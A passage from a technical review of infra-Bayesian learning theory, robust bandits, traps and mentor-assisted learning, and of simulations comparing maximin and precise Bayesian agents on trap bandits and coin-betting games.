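Some guarantees use neither a credal set nor Bayesian beliefs. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent that can ask a mentor for help as it tries to make a long series of decisions without an irreparable mistake. They first prove that if the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated, any agent that asks on a shrinking share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor would certainly avoid one.

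The agent can succeed if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is simple enough to learn and if similar situations call for similar actions. It follows a standard learning algorithm, but asks for help when the current situation is too far from any in which the mentor chose the action the agent is considering. As the number of steps grows, the share of steps on which the agent asks for help approaches zero, and so does its extra risk of catastrophe compared with the mentor.

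These guarantees include rates, but they are slow when situations have many features. With n features and T steps, the bound on requests grows as T^((4n + 1)/(4n + 2)), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Over a million steps, the bound is 100,000 requests with one feature and about 720,000 with ten.

Plaut and colleagues' 2025 paper extends the approach to agents that must also earn high rewards. It compares the agent with a mentor who starts from the same state, so an agent that ruins its environment gets no credit for coping well afterwards. To show why the agent needs outside help, the paper describes a choice between two unfamiliar actions, one leading to permanently high rewards and the other to permanently low ones. Without further information, an agent cannot guarantee a good result. A credal set wouldn't help it choose, but a mentor could.

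## Proofs about learning when the true environment cannot be modelled

Cohen and Hutter's safety proof assumes realizability. Infra-Bayesian learning theory is meant to provide guarantees without that assumption, and its main results concern how much reward an agent receives while it learns.

### Why an exact model doesn't fit inside the agent

An agent cannot exactly simulate something that needs more computation than the agent has. The world contains the agent's own hardware as well as everything else, so an exact model of the world would have to include the agent running the model. The same problem arises when agents model each other. Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), which sets out a mathematical research programme for AI alignment, gives the example of Alice simulating Bob while he simulates her, which leads to an infinite loop.

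*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes a related difficulty called the grain of truth problem. Suppose Alice and Bob play a game, and each assumes that the other's strategy belongs to a certain class. A strategy that learns to do well against everything in the class may itself be outside the class. If Bob uses such a strategy, Alice's hypotheses do not include it.

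A precise Bayesian with the wrong hypotheses can grow more confident without becoming more accurate. In an example from *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, an agent assumes that a coin has a fixed bias and starts out treating every bias as equally likely. After h heads in n flips, it gives the next head a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2). But the coin lands in runs that double in length: one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. After 2,047 flips, the agent puts the probability of heads at 2/3 and is 95% sure that the bias lies between about 0.65 and 0.69. The next 2,048 flips are all tails. After them, the agent gives tails a probability of about 2/3, but the next 4,096 flips are all heads.

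A hypothesis about doubling runs would solve this particular problem. But Kosoy argues that some feature of the real world will always be too complex for the agent's hypotheses, and that Bayesian agents therefore have "a dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity".

One reader objected that an agent can sometimes identify a process it could never simulate. Suppose a hidden rule takes a network and reports either the size of its largest fully connected group or the size of its largest group with no connections. Both are hard to compute for large networks, but asking about a single fully connected network reveals which rule is in use. A reply accepted this but called such cases contrived, because nobody is likely to write down a set of hypotheses that an agent can feasibly learn from and that also contains an exact description of the universe.

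Another agent can exploit a gap in an agent's hypotheses. In a second example from the essay, a skilled predictor called Omega asks Bob one of two yes-or-no questions, and each answer is equally likely to be yes or no. A correct bet wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1. Bob is a precise agent who thinks he will be right half the time, so he expects to gain 5 cents and bets. Omega predicts his bets and, whenever he would get at least one question wrong, asks him such a question. This happens three-quarters of the time, so Bob loses 47.5 cents on average.

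A maximin agent whose credal set leaves Omega's choice of question open would refuse to bet, and so would a precise agent that expected to lose three-quarters of the time. According to the essay, Bob could expect to lose that often only if he stopped assuming that his bet doesn't affect the right answer.

### Hypotheses that describe part of the world

An infra-Bayesian hypothesis describes some features of the environment and leaves the rest to an imaginary adversary. For example, a hypothesis might state that every even-numbered coin flip lands heads and place no restriction on the others. Its credal set contains every distribution over sequences whose even flips all land heads. An agent could learn this rule and benefit from it, however complicated the process behind the odd flips.

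In the full theory, each distribution also has an offset, which the infra-Bayesian update uses to account for what the agent's plan would have earned if events had gone differently. Aryal and colleagues have implemented the full theory for small problems. The results below need only ordinary credal sets.

Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, gives the example of a system that sets a town's traffic lights each day. Two roads lead from a residential area, one to the beach and one to the cinema, and a third road crosses both. The average number of people who go out and the average traffic on the crossing road are constant. But the weather, the films and the lights affect how people divide between the beach and the cinema. Each hypothesis therefore fixes the two averages and leaves the division to the adversary.

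Suppose 800 people go out each day, 400 drivers use the crossing road, and each set of lights has a one-minute cycle. If every road has a green light for half the cycle, a driver waits an average of 7.5 seconds at each set. The 800 people wait a total of 100 minutes, and so do the 400 drivers, who each pass two sets. The overall wait is 200 minutes however people divide between the beach and the cinema.

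The system could instead give the beach road a green light for two-thirds of the cycle and the cinema road one-third. The overall wait would fall to about 156 minutes if everyone went to the beach, but rise to about 289 if everyone went to the cinema. With a one-minute cycle, splitting the green time equally gives the shortest worst-case wait. To find this setting, the system has to learn the figures 800 and 400, but it doesn't have to predict where people will go. If only 400 people went out, giving their roads a green light for a third of the cycle would give the shortest worst-case wait.

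### The robust bandit game

A *bandit* problem is one in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options, called arms after the levers of slot machines, and sees only the result of the arm it chose. In a *robust bandit*, each hypothesis h assigns a credal set h(x) to every arm x. The agent knows which hypotheses are possible and how rewards depend on outcomes. An adversary secretly selects the true hypothesis, h\*, and then each round proceeds as follows:

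1. The agent chooses an arm x.
2. The adversary chooses any distribution P from h\*(x).
3. The game draws an outcome y from P and shows it to the agent.
4. The agent receives the reward r(x, y).

The adversary can choose a different distribution each round and can respond to everything that has happened so far. The guaranteed value of an arm, the best guaranteed value and the regret over T rounds are:

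v\*(x) = min { E_P[r(x, y)] : P in h\*(x) }

V\* = max over x of v\*(x)

R_T = T × V\* − (expected total reward over T rounds)

If regret grows more slowly than T, the agent's average reward eventually reaches or exceeds V\*, apart from a shrinking error.

In the traffic-light example, V\* is −200, because the reward is minus the waiting time. If everyone goes to the beach every day, a system that keeps the lights equal has no regret, although it could have saved about 44 minutes a day by favouring the beach road. The benchmark neither rewards the agent for exploiting patterns that the true hypothesis leaves out nor penalises it for missing them.

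*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) uses this modest benchmark because, in some problems with several steps per episode, an agent's regret against the best action in hindsight must grow exponentially with episode length. This result does not apply to regret measured against V\*.

The proofs still assume that at least one of the agent's hypotheses is true, but a hypothesis can be a partial description of the environment, which is much easier to get right than a complete one. If several hypotheses are true, the agent eventually earns at least the highest value that any of them guarantees. A designer could ensure that one hypothesis is true by including one that allows anything to happen, but that hypothesis would guarantee only the worst possible reward, so the agent would have no useful guarantee if all its other hypotheses were false.

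### How quickly the agent can learn

Kosoy proved in 2024 that an agent can keep its regret over T rounds to the order of √T, ignoring logarithmic factors, when the hypotheses are suitably linear. If rewards ran from 0 to 1 and the bound were exactly √T, the agent would fall short of V\* by an average of at most 0.01 a round over 10,000 rounds and 0.001 a round over a million.

In these linear problems, each hypothesis consists of equations that the average outcome must satisfy, such as "trips to the beach and the cinema add up to 800". Kosoy warns that hypotheses made up of inequalities, such as "this arm's average reward is at least 0.7", often have poor regret bounds. The bound also gets worse when the solutions to the equations barely touch the set of possible outcomes, because a small error in the equations can then greatly change what the adversary can do.

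In 2025, Appel and Kosoy extended the theory well beyond linear problems. Their algorithm makes predictions with a kind of prediction market, in which each hypothesis is a bettor and the agent's predictions are the odds. It sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. No bettor can keep profiting, so the predictions must eventually fit any true hypothesis.

The market needs one extra bettor, who always bets that rewards will be lower than predicted. Suppose a true hypothesis guarantees an average reward of at least 0.7 from an arm whose actual average is 0.8. A prediction of 0.9 is consistent with the hypothesis but too high, so the extra bettor profits until the prediction comes down.

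Appel and Kosoy also apply the theory to reinforcement learning in episodes, where the agent moves between S states using A actions. Their bound on regret over T episodes grows as √T, whereas the best earlier bound grew as T^(2/3), but the new bound depends more heavily on the number of states. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, and allowing for a difference in how the two results scale rewards, the new bound is lower only when T exceeds about S⁷ × A. With ten states and two actions, that is 20 million episodes. The algorithm is also too slow to run on large problems.

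### Which problems a fast algorithm can solve

Kosoy and Pathak addressed the problem of speed in October 2026 with an algorithm for a class of linear robust bandits. Its regret grows as √T, ignoring logarithmic factors, and its running time grows only polynomially with T and the size of the problem. No algorithm can improve on √T by more than logarithmic factors, because the class includes ordinary linear bandits, for which the same limit holds. Kosoy and Pathak first found an algorithm with a bound of T^(2/3), and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used their notes to improve the bound to √T.

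The arms and the outcomes in this class must each form a ball, the set of all points within a fixed distance of a centre. Small changes, such as replacing the ball of outcomes with a *simplex* (the set of all probability distributions over a finite list), make the problem *NP-hard*. A fast algorithm for every case would then also give fast solutions to a large family of problems that most computer scientists believe have none.

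| Arms | Outcomes | Equations | Fast learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | Ball | Linear | Yes |
| Simplex | Ball | Linear | Yes |
| Ball | Simplex | Linear | NP-hard |
| General flat-sided shape | Ball | Linear | NP-hard |
| Ball | Ball | Arm and outcome multiplied together | NP-hard |

Excluding the simplex of outcomes is a serious limitation for safety, because people often describe dangers with a short list of outcomes, such as "crash" and "no crash". NP-hardness describes the worst cases, so a fast algorithm might still handle many practical cases.

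In each hard case in the table, finding the best arm is difficult even for an agent that knows the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a problem in which such an agent can find the best arm easily, but learning the hypothesis is hard.

### Optimism about what the agent hasn't learned

The algorithms choose arms by their worst case, but they don't avoid unfamiliar arms. Kosoy and Pathak begin with a simpler algorithm, the one with the T^(2/3) bound. It keeps a record, initially empty, of the average outcomes it treats as possible for each arm. If any arm has no recorded outcomes, the algorithm plays that arm. Otherwise, it plays the arm with the best worst case over the recorded outcomes. It plays each chosen arm for a block of rounds, then enlarges the record if the average result falls outside it.

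Leaving a bad outcome out of the record can only make an arm look better, so the algorithm is optimistic about whatever it hasn't seen. The faster algorithm is also optimistic, but it ends a block as soon as the results differ enough from its record.

This optimism is standard in bandit problems. If an arm turns out worse than expected, the agent learns from the result and can try another. Optimism also encourages the agent to try novel acts, contrary to the argument that a maximin agent will avoid them because it knows least about them. The infra-Bayesian agent assumes the worst about whatever a hypothesis leaves open, but these algorithms are optimistic about which hypothesis is true.

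Any agent with a useful regret bound has to explore to some extent. Suppose a familiar arm guarantees 0.6 a round, while a new arm guarantees 0.9 under one hypothesis and 0.1 under another. An agent that never tries the new arm has a regret of 0.3 a round if the first hypothesis is true. Trying it for 100 rounds under the second hypothesis loses at most 50 in guaranteed value, which is negligible over a million rounds. Cohen and Hutter's agent, if pessimistic enough, would stay with the familiar arm until its mentor tried the other.

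Low regret also does not mean that disasters are rare. Suppose one arm pays 0.8 every time, and another pays 1 but has a known 0.1% chance of losing 100 instead. The second arm is worth 0.999 − 0.1 = 0.899 on average, so V\* is 0.899. An agent that plays it 10,000 times has no regret and causes about ten disasters. The designer could prevent this by assigning a larger loss to disasters, as Soares recommends, but that would widen the range of rewards and weaken the regret bounds.

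### Traps

In a bandit problem, a bad choice doesn't reduce the agent's options in later rounds. In other environments it can lead to a *trap*, a state that permanently reduces what the agent can earn. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an example much like Plaut and colleagues' choice between two unfamiliar actions. In one environment, action a earns 1 at every step, but taking action b even once means earning 0 forever. In another, the actions are reversed. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in and chooses at random has a regret of half the available reward in both.

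Many proofs avoid the problem by assuming that there are no traps or by dividing time into episodes. Appel and Kosoy's reinforcement learning result takes the second approach. Each episode starts from the same state, so a fatal mistake ruins only one episode. Kosoy points out that algorithms with such guarantees, if designed for a wide enough range of environments, eventually enter every trap they encounter. That would be unacceptable in surgery or spacecraft control, unless the agent could first learn in a reliable simulation.

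Kosoy's 2019 solution lets the agent delegate some actions to an advisor. The advisor must never enter a trap, and must have at least a small chance of taking the best long-term action. From time to time, the agent draws a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities and starts following the best policy for that hypothesis. It discards hypotheses once they become sufficiently improbable. It takes an action itself only if every remaining hypothesis gives the advisor some chance of taking that action, and otherwise delegates.

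If the agent looks about M steps ahead, the bound on its regret grows as M^(3/4) and the bound on the number of delegations as M^(1/4). For M = 100 million, these terms alone give a regret of 1% of the maximum reward and 100 delegations. The full bounds are much weaker because both also grow with the number of hypotheses to the power of 3/2. With 100 hypotheses, this factor alone multiplies them by 1,000.

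This agent assigns ordinary probabilities to a finite list of hypotheses that includes the truth. When it tests whether an action is safe, it considers every remaining hypothesis regardless of probability, much as a worst-case rule would, but it learns what is safe from the advisor. Plaut and colleagues also rely on a mentor, so neither result shows that infra-Bayesian hypotheses protect an agent from traps.

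*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* treats traps and missing hypotheses as separate problems and offers infra-Bayesianism as one approach to the second. When there are traps, approximating a precise agent's best plan is NP-hard even if the agent has only a few simple hypotheses. One of Kosoy's proposals is an *expanding safety envelope*, in which the agent starts with actions it knows are safe and uses them to discover others, which may reveal more in turn. For example, a robot might test a floor with a light weight before stepping on it. Kosoy acknowledges that an agent with a rich set of hypotheses could identify new safe actions only approximately.

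Another proposal is a *metacognitive agent*, which can run programs internally and learn from their outputs. Running a program rarely does irreversible harm, so the agent could improve its plans by experimenting with computations before it acts in the world. Kosoy has also suggested that agents should be optimistic about uncertainty they can resolve with little loss and pessimistic about uncertainty they could resolve only by risking a large loss. For example, an agent would try an unfamiliar route to work but wouldn't eat an unfamiliar mushroom. Kosoy presents these ideas as directions for research, and the regret bounds for robust bandits don't cover them.

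### A maximin rule in AIXI

Maximin is also connected to AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program can describe and gives simpler ones more weight. Some of these programs eventually stop making predictions, and no algorithm can identify them all in advance. AIXI's probabilities for the next observation can therefore add up to less than one, which makes them a *semimeasure*.

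Researchers have often interpreted the probability that AIXI leaves unassigned as the chance that the agent dies. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, suggest treating it as ignorance. Suppose there are two possible observations, and AIXI gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, leaving 0.2 unassigned. The credal set then contains every distribution that results from dividing the 0.2 between them. If the observations are worth 10 and 4 respectively, the lower expectation assigns all of the 0.2 to the worse one, which gives 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7.

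Wyeth and Hutter show that the Choquet integral, a standard way of averaging over a semimeasure, equals this lower expectation. An agent that maximises it therefore follows the maximin rule. If the lowest possible reward is 0, the integral gives AIXI's usual value, because in the worst case the agent receives no further reward, as if it had died. Under the new interpretation, a program can also approximate the agent's expected utility ever more closely from below for a broad class of utility functions. This is not always possible if the missing probability is interpreted as the chance of death.

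They caution that treating the missing probability as ignorance doesn't by itself justify pessimism, since one could instead rescale the probabilities to add up to one. Wyeth has also said that any application to safety would come much later.

One of their examples shows that the maximin interpretation can even make the agent less careful. At each step, action 1 gives a reward of 1, while action 2 gives a reward of 2 but has a 50% chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. Each step's reward counts half as much as the previous step's. If the agent gets nothing after the interaction ends, always taking action 1 is worth 1 and always taking action 2 is worth 2/3, so the agent takes action 1. But the lowest reward in this environment is 1, so the maximin agent assumes that it will keep getting at least 1 per step even if the interaction ends. Always taking action 2 is then worth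 4/3, so the agent prefers it.

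## Simulations that compare imprecise and precise agents

Two research groups have used simulations to compare how maximin agents and ordinary ones do on the same problem, which a regret bound doesn't show. Their results seem to conflict. Aryal and colleagues built a small infra-Bayesian agent that avoided disasters that a precise agent failed to avoid. In *Ambiguous Decisions in Bayesianism and Imprecise Probability*, Radzvilas, Peden and De Pretis describe a betting game in which a precise agent outearned nine kinds of imprecise agent and was also better at avoiding net losses.

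### The interval bandit

To check that their agent worked, Aryal and colleagues first gave it a single distribution instead of a set. It made exactly the same choices as an ordinary Bayesian agent in four bandit problems.

In the next simulation, the infra-Bayesian agent chooses between two arms that each pay 1 or nothing. Arm 1 pays with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The probabilities can change at every step, and the agent doesn't know how, so it can't learn from past results. It always plays arm 2, because that arm's lowest possible probability of paying is higher.

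Each precise agent in this test was certain of one corner of the range. An agent certain that the probabilities are 0.7 for arm 1 and 0.4 for arm 2 plays arm 1. If they are actually 0.3 and 0.8, it earns 0.5 less per step than it could have. The infra-Bayesian agent plays arm 2 and earns at most 0.3 less per step than it could have, which happens when the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.4. But Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a precise agent with a uniform prior over the whole range would also play arm 2, because it yields 0.6 on average and arm 1 yields 0.5. The test therefore shows how much damage an overconfident prior can do, but it doesn't show that maximin beats a reasonable prior.

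Arm 2 has a better worst case and a better best case, so most sensible rules would choose it. Other ranges could reverse the result. Suppose arm 1 gives a reward with a probability between 0.3 and 0.9, and arm 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. The maximin agent still plays arm 2 and can fall short of the better arm by up to 0.5 per step. A precise agent with a uniform prior plays arm 1 and can fall short by at most 0.3. Aryal and colleagues measured worst-case regret, which an agent that maximises its guaranteed reward doesn't necessarily minimise.

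The infra-Bayesian agent keeps playing arm 2 even if arm 1 gives a reward more often for thousands of steps. Aryal and colleagues defend this by arguing that an adversary might be making arm 1 look attractive, then lower its reward once the agent switches. If there is no such adversary, the agent could lose 0.3 per step indefinitely.

The same agent also did well on *Newcomb's problem*. A predictor puts $10 in a closed box only if it expects the agent to take that box alone and leave an open box containing $1. If the predictor is right with probability a, taking only the closed box is worth $10a on average and taking both is worth $(11 − 10a), so the agent should take only the closed box when a is above 0.55, and it did. However, it already knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so there was no ambiguity for the maximin rule to address. It succeeded because it took account of how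 its policy affected the prediction, which a precise agent could also do.

### The trap bandit

The test most relevant to safety is the two-armed one described earlier. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. If the world is risky, the arm that rewards more often also occasionally loses 1,000.

The infra-Bayesian agent has ordinary probabilities for which arm gives more reward, but none for whether the world is risky. The precise agents start with a probability of either 1% or 99% that the world is risky. Some are greedy, meaning they play the arm with the higher expected value. Others use Thompson sampling, meaning they draw a hypothesis at random according to their current probabilities and play the best arm for that hypothesis.

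| Risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Greedy, prior of 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling, prior of 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 |
| 99% | Greedy, prior of 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling, prior of 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Greedy, prior of 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |
| 1% | Thompson sampling, prior of 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 |

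The median regrets in mostly risky worlds imply a 1% chance of losing 1,000 on each pull of the trapped arm. The trapped arm then yields an average of 0.7 − 10 = −9.3 per pull and the other arm 0.3, so each pull of the trapped arm adds 9.6 to the agent's regret. The infra-Bayesian agent's median regret of 9.6 therefore corresponds to one pull. The largest regrets, 960, correspond to 100 pulls, which suggests each run lasted 100 steps.

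The greedy agent with the wrong prior typically pulled the trapped arm about 64 times. It could learn that the world was risky only from a catastrophe. An arm with a 1% chance of catastrophe per pull has a 63% chance of causing at least one catastrophe over 100 pulls, which is close to the 65% in the table.

### How much suspicion is enough

A precise agent doesn't need a prior anywhere near 99% to avoid the trap. Suppose it knows which arm usually pays more and gives a probability of q to the world being risky. That arm is then worth:

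0.7 − 10q

The other arm is worth 0.3, so the agent avoids the trap whenever q is above 0.04. A designer with no idea how common risky worlds are might start the agent at 50%, or at 10% if traps seemed unlikely, and either would make it cautious.

Aryal and colleagues tested no prior probability of a trap between 1% and 99%. The drop in the catastrophe rate from 65% to 4% is therefore an advantage over an agent that began 99% sure there was no trap. The advantage should almost disappear against a precise agent with a prior well above 4%. The infra-Bayesian agent acts as though the world were certainly risky, which explains why its results match those of the greedy agent with a prior of 99%. Soares had made the general point in *Knightian uncertainty* that when nature really is adversarial, a Bayesian who expects it to be also becomes cautious.

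The infra-Bayesian design spares the designer from choosing q, but someone still has to think of the risky worlds, put them in the credal set and decide how bad the loss is. The size of the loss matters a great deal. If the trap caused a loss of 50 instead of 1,000, the higher-reward arm would be worth 0.2 in a risky world, slightly less than the other arm. The maximin agent would still avoid that arm, giving up 0.4 per step in safe worlds to gain 0.1 in risky ones. A precise agent would avoid it only if it thought at least 80% of worlds were risky.

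In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret of 39.6 comes from playing the worse arm 99 times out of 100. It cannot discover its mistake, because that arm behaves identically in safe and risky worlds. The precise agent with the right prior had a catastrophe in 1.5% of runs, but even if each counts as a loss of 1,000, the average loss is only about 15 per run. The infra-Bayesian agent's caution would be worthwhile here only if a catastrophe were more than twice as bad as the designer had assumed.

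### Betting on a coin of unknown bias

Radzvilas, Peden and De Pretis first reported their simulations in *The Ambiguity Dilemma for Imprecise Bayesians*. A player watches four tosses of a coin and may then bet on the fifth. The bet is a ticket that pays 1 if the coin lands heads. The computer picks the ticket's price, d, at random between 0 and 1, and the player can buy the ticket, sell it (which amounts to betting on tails) or abstain. A test consists of 1,000 such games with the same coin, and the player remembers every toss. The coin's chance of heads is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%, depending on the test. Players know that this chance is fixed, but not what it is.

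The precise player, whom the researchers call Stan, starts with a *flat prior* (every bias equally likely), as did the agent that was misled by doubling runs of heads and tails. This prior is equivalent to having already seen one head and one tail. Stan takes whichever side of the bet has the higher expected payoff.

*A comparison of imprecise Bayesianism and Dempster–Shafer theory* (Radzvilas, Peden and colleagues, 2024) describes a follow-up with the same game. The imprecise players start with a credal set whose extremes are equivalent to having seen 1 head and 99 tails, and 99 heads and 1 tail. After h heads in n tosses, their probability of heads ranges from (h + 1)/(n + 100) to (h + 99)/(n + 100).

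Suppose 24 of the first 25 tosses land heads and the ticket costs 0.55. Stan's probability of heads is about 0.93, so his expected payoff from buying is 0.38. The imprecise players' probabilities range from 0.2 to 0.984, so their lowest expected payoff is −0.35 for buying and −0.434 for selling. A maximin player therefore abstains, despite the evidence for heads.

Stan earned more than the imprecise players overall. Some of them matched Stan when the coin was close to fair, but none did better than Stan with any coin, and Stan beat them all when the coin had a strong bias. Among the imprecise rules in the follow-up, maximin earned the least and an "optimist" rule earned the most. The optimist rule gives three-quarters of the weight to a bet's highest expected payoff and a quarter to its lowest. Stan was also ahead after only five games, so the imprecise players didn't have an early advantage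 that they later lost.

The maximin player abstained in about 77 games out of 1,000. It abstains whenever the price falls inside its range of probabilities. Because the price is random, the chance of abstaining equals the width of that range, which is 98/(n + 100). On average, the player therefore abstains in about 13 of the first 20 games, but in only about one game in 50 by the end.

This delay greatly reduces earnings at first but makes little difference later. With a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, Stan can expect to earn about 8.1 in the first 20 games, compared with 4.3 for the maximin player. Over all 1,000 games, the maximin player earns about 2% less. Radzvilas and colleagues accept that some of the differences are small, but point out that small differences can matter in a competition, such as a race to make a discovery.

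### Why caution didn't prevent net losses

Stan also had fewer *net losses*, meaning points in a test at which a player's total losses exceeded its total winnings. This is surprising, since a player cannot lose a game in which it abstains. Radzvilas and colleagues explain that every player who bets eventually loses some bets, and Stan had usually won enough earlier to cover them. A player that had abstained in the early games had no winnings from those games to cover its later losses.

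In the follow-up, two imprecise rules came close to Stan on this measure. One was minimax regret, and the other gave three-quarters of the weight to the lowest expected payoff. Maximin did worse than both.

A "dominance" rule performed worst by far. The rule excludes a bet only if the bet's highest expected payoff is below the lowest expected payoff of some alternative. While the player's range of probabilities was wide, the rule excluded nothing, so the player chose at random between buying, selling and abstaining. The player earned considerably more when the researchers replaced the random choice with an optimistic one. A designer who adopted such a permissive rule in the hope of caution could end up with a machine that bets at random, depending on how it breaks ties.

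Counting net losses is a crude test of safety because it ignores their size. A player that abstains from nine games and loses 0.02 on the tenth counts the same as one that has lost 5. A player that never bet would have no net losses. Radzvilas and colleagues chose the measure because a stricter one would have required them to decide which losses were unacceptable, which is the most important decision for a machine that can cause disasters.

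### Belief inertia and the ambiguity dilemma

The imprecise players knew nothing about the coin at the start, so giving them a range from 0.01 to 0.99 assumed more knowledge than they had. A set of every possible starting belief would represent their ignorance better, but belief inertia would stop the players from learning. For example, a starting belief equivalent to having seen 1 head and 999,999 tails would still give heads a probability of about 0.0001 after 100 heads in a row.

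Peden, Radzvilas and colleagues (2025), in *Ambiguity, Coherence and Performance*, note that leaving out probabilities of 0 and 1 isn't enough to prevent inertia. For example, if the most extreme probability functions in a set give heads probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 whatever the evidence, the range never narrows.

Sets that can learn may still do so at very different speeds. The calculation that gives 77 abstentions for the maximin player in the simulations also gives the figures for other sets:

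| Imaginary earlier tosses | Starting range for heads | Expected abstentions in 1,000 games |
|---|---|---|
| 3, with 1 or 2 heads | 0.33 to 0.67 | 1 |
| 100, with 1 to 99 heads | 0.01 to 0.99 | 77 |
| 10,000, with 1 to 9,999 heads | 0.0001 to 0.9999 | 811 |
| Any number | 0 to 1 | 1,000 |

The starting ranges for 100 and 10,000 imaginary tosses are almost the same, but the maximin player abstains about ten times as often with 10,000. A designer who checked only the width of the starting range would miss this difference. The designer chooses the number of imaginary tosses, just as they would choose a precise agent's prior, and that number determines how long the player stays cautious.

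This trade-off is the *ambiguity dilemma*. An agent with a wider set represents its ignorance more faithfully, but it learns more slowly and so makes worse decisions in this game. None of the nine decision rules avoided the dilemma. Radzvilas and colleagues suggest that the choice between precise and imprecise beliefs depends on the application. They don't regard the dilemma as a reason to abandon imprecise beliefs, but they suggest that a designer who wants an AI system to make successful practical decisions might do without them.

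### Other ways to update

Since slow learning causes the problem, a faster method of updating might solve it. Radzvilas and colleagues tested *Dempster–Shafer theory*, which combines pieces of evidence by a different rule and never produces a wider range than ordinary updating. After 24 heads in 25 tosses, the range was 0.206 to 0.976, compared with 0.2 to 0.984 under ordinary updating. The difference was too small to affect the players' earnings.

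Peden and colleagues tested a method called *Alpha Cut*, which discards any distribution that gave the evidence a much lower probability than the best distribution in the set did. They set the cut-off at 75% of the probability the best distribution gave. With the optimist rule, the player using Alpha Cut did no better than one that updated normally.

Alpha Cut lets a player start with every possible belief and still learn, but it has odd effects. After a single head, the player's range for the probability of heads narrows to 0.75 to 1, which rules out a fair coin. If the next 199 tosses are also heads, the range stays the same.

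Alpha Cut can also lead a player into a sure loss. If a player starts with a range of 0.01 to 0.99 and sees three heads and a tail, its lowest probability for heads is 0.736 when it considers a bet on heads, and its lowest probability for tails is 0.721 when it considers a bet on tails. If tickets on heads and on tails each cost 0.60, even a maximin player would buy both, paying 1.20 for a certain return of 1.

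A method called *calibration* did match Stan. At each step, the player uses a statistical confidence interval for the coin's bias as its range of probabilities. It can start with the full range from 0 to 1 and still learn quickly, so it avoids belief inertia. The version that matched Stan combined the optimist rule with 50% confidence intervals, which are much narrower than the 95% intervals common in science. Players that combined calibration with other rules did worse unless they made the same choices as the optimist.

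So imprecise beliefs don't have to make an agent slow to learn. But the imprecise player that caught up with Stan did so by behaving almost exactly like Stan, and its decision rule gave most weight to the best case. Calibration can also expose an agent to a sure loss over a sequence of bets, although Peden and colleagues think an agent might avoid this by taking its past choices into account.

### Why the results differ

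Much of the apparent conflict comes from the choice of precise agent. In Aryal and colleagues' simulations, the clearest win for imprecision was over a precise agent with a very bad prior. Radzvilas and colleagues compared their imprecise players with a precise agent whose prior suited the game. They acknowledge that countless precise players with worse priors would lose to the imprecise ones.

One such player uses a prior from the credal set itself, starting as if it had seen 1 head and 99 tails. Suppose the coin actually lands heads 90% of the time. A player that knew the bias would earn 410 on average over 1,000 games. Stan can expect to fall short of that by less than 1, the maximin player by about 8, and the precise player with the bad prior by about 15. The maximin player similarly finishes between the players with good and bad priors in the trap bandit. Together, the simulations support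 using maximin to protect against a bad prior, though a designer who could have chosen a good prior would do better with that.

Radzvilas and colleagues also suggest a change to the game that they think would favour maximin. Players would guess the total number of heads in all 5,000 tosses, and they expect Stan to start out confident that the total is about half. But Stan's flat prior makes every total from 0 to 5,000 equally likely. The change would not hurt Stan, though it would hurt a precise player that began nearly certain the coin was fair.

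The stakes differ too. No bet on the coin can lose more than 1, while one catastrophe in the trap bandit loses more than ten times what the agent could expect to earn in a whole run. Higher stakes would make Stan cautious as well. In the example with 24 heads, if losses were 100 times as large, buying the ticket would be worth about −3.7 to Stan and selling it even less, so Stan would abstain.

Evidence is also easier to get in the betting game than in the trap bandit, because the player sees every toss whether or not it bets. A few dozen tosses are enough to make good bets, and a player that waits for more evidence gives up winnings. In the trap bandit, the agent learns about the danger only by risking it, and it learns slowly. A precise agent that began 99% sure of a trap would need roughly 770 pulls without a catastrophe before its probability of a trap fell below 4%.

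Neither simulation lets an agent avoid risk without giving something up. Someone who knows the coin's bias almost always has a profitable bet, so abstaining gives up money on average. In the trap bandit, avoiding the arm with the higher payoff gives up 0.4 per step if the world is safe. If a machine could decline a risky act without losing anything, a maximin agent would look better in both kinds of test, and so would a precise agent with a pessimistic prior.

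### When the truth is missing from the set

The main argument for infra-Bayesianism concerns environments an agent cannot model, but these simulations barely test it. In the trap bandit, every agent's hypotheses include the true world, and the bad prior gives it too little weight. In the betting game, the players all correctly assume the coin's bias never changes. Radzvilas and colleagues leave uncertainty about such structural assumptions to future work, but think imprecise methods might do well under it.

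A credal set may give no protection if all its members share the same false assumption. Suppose the coin lands heads 90% of the time for the first 500 games and 10% of the time after that. When the change comes, Stan's probability of heads is typically about 0.90, and the maximin player's probabilities range from about 0.87 to 0.90. Both will buy tickets that cost 0.50 and lose an average of 0.40 on each. If the price stays at 0.50, Stan keeps buying for about 500 games and the maximin player for about 475.

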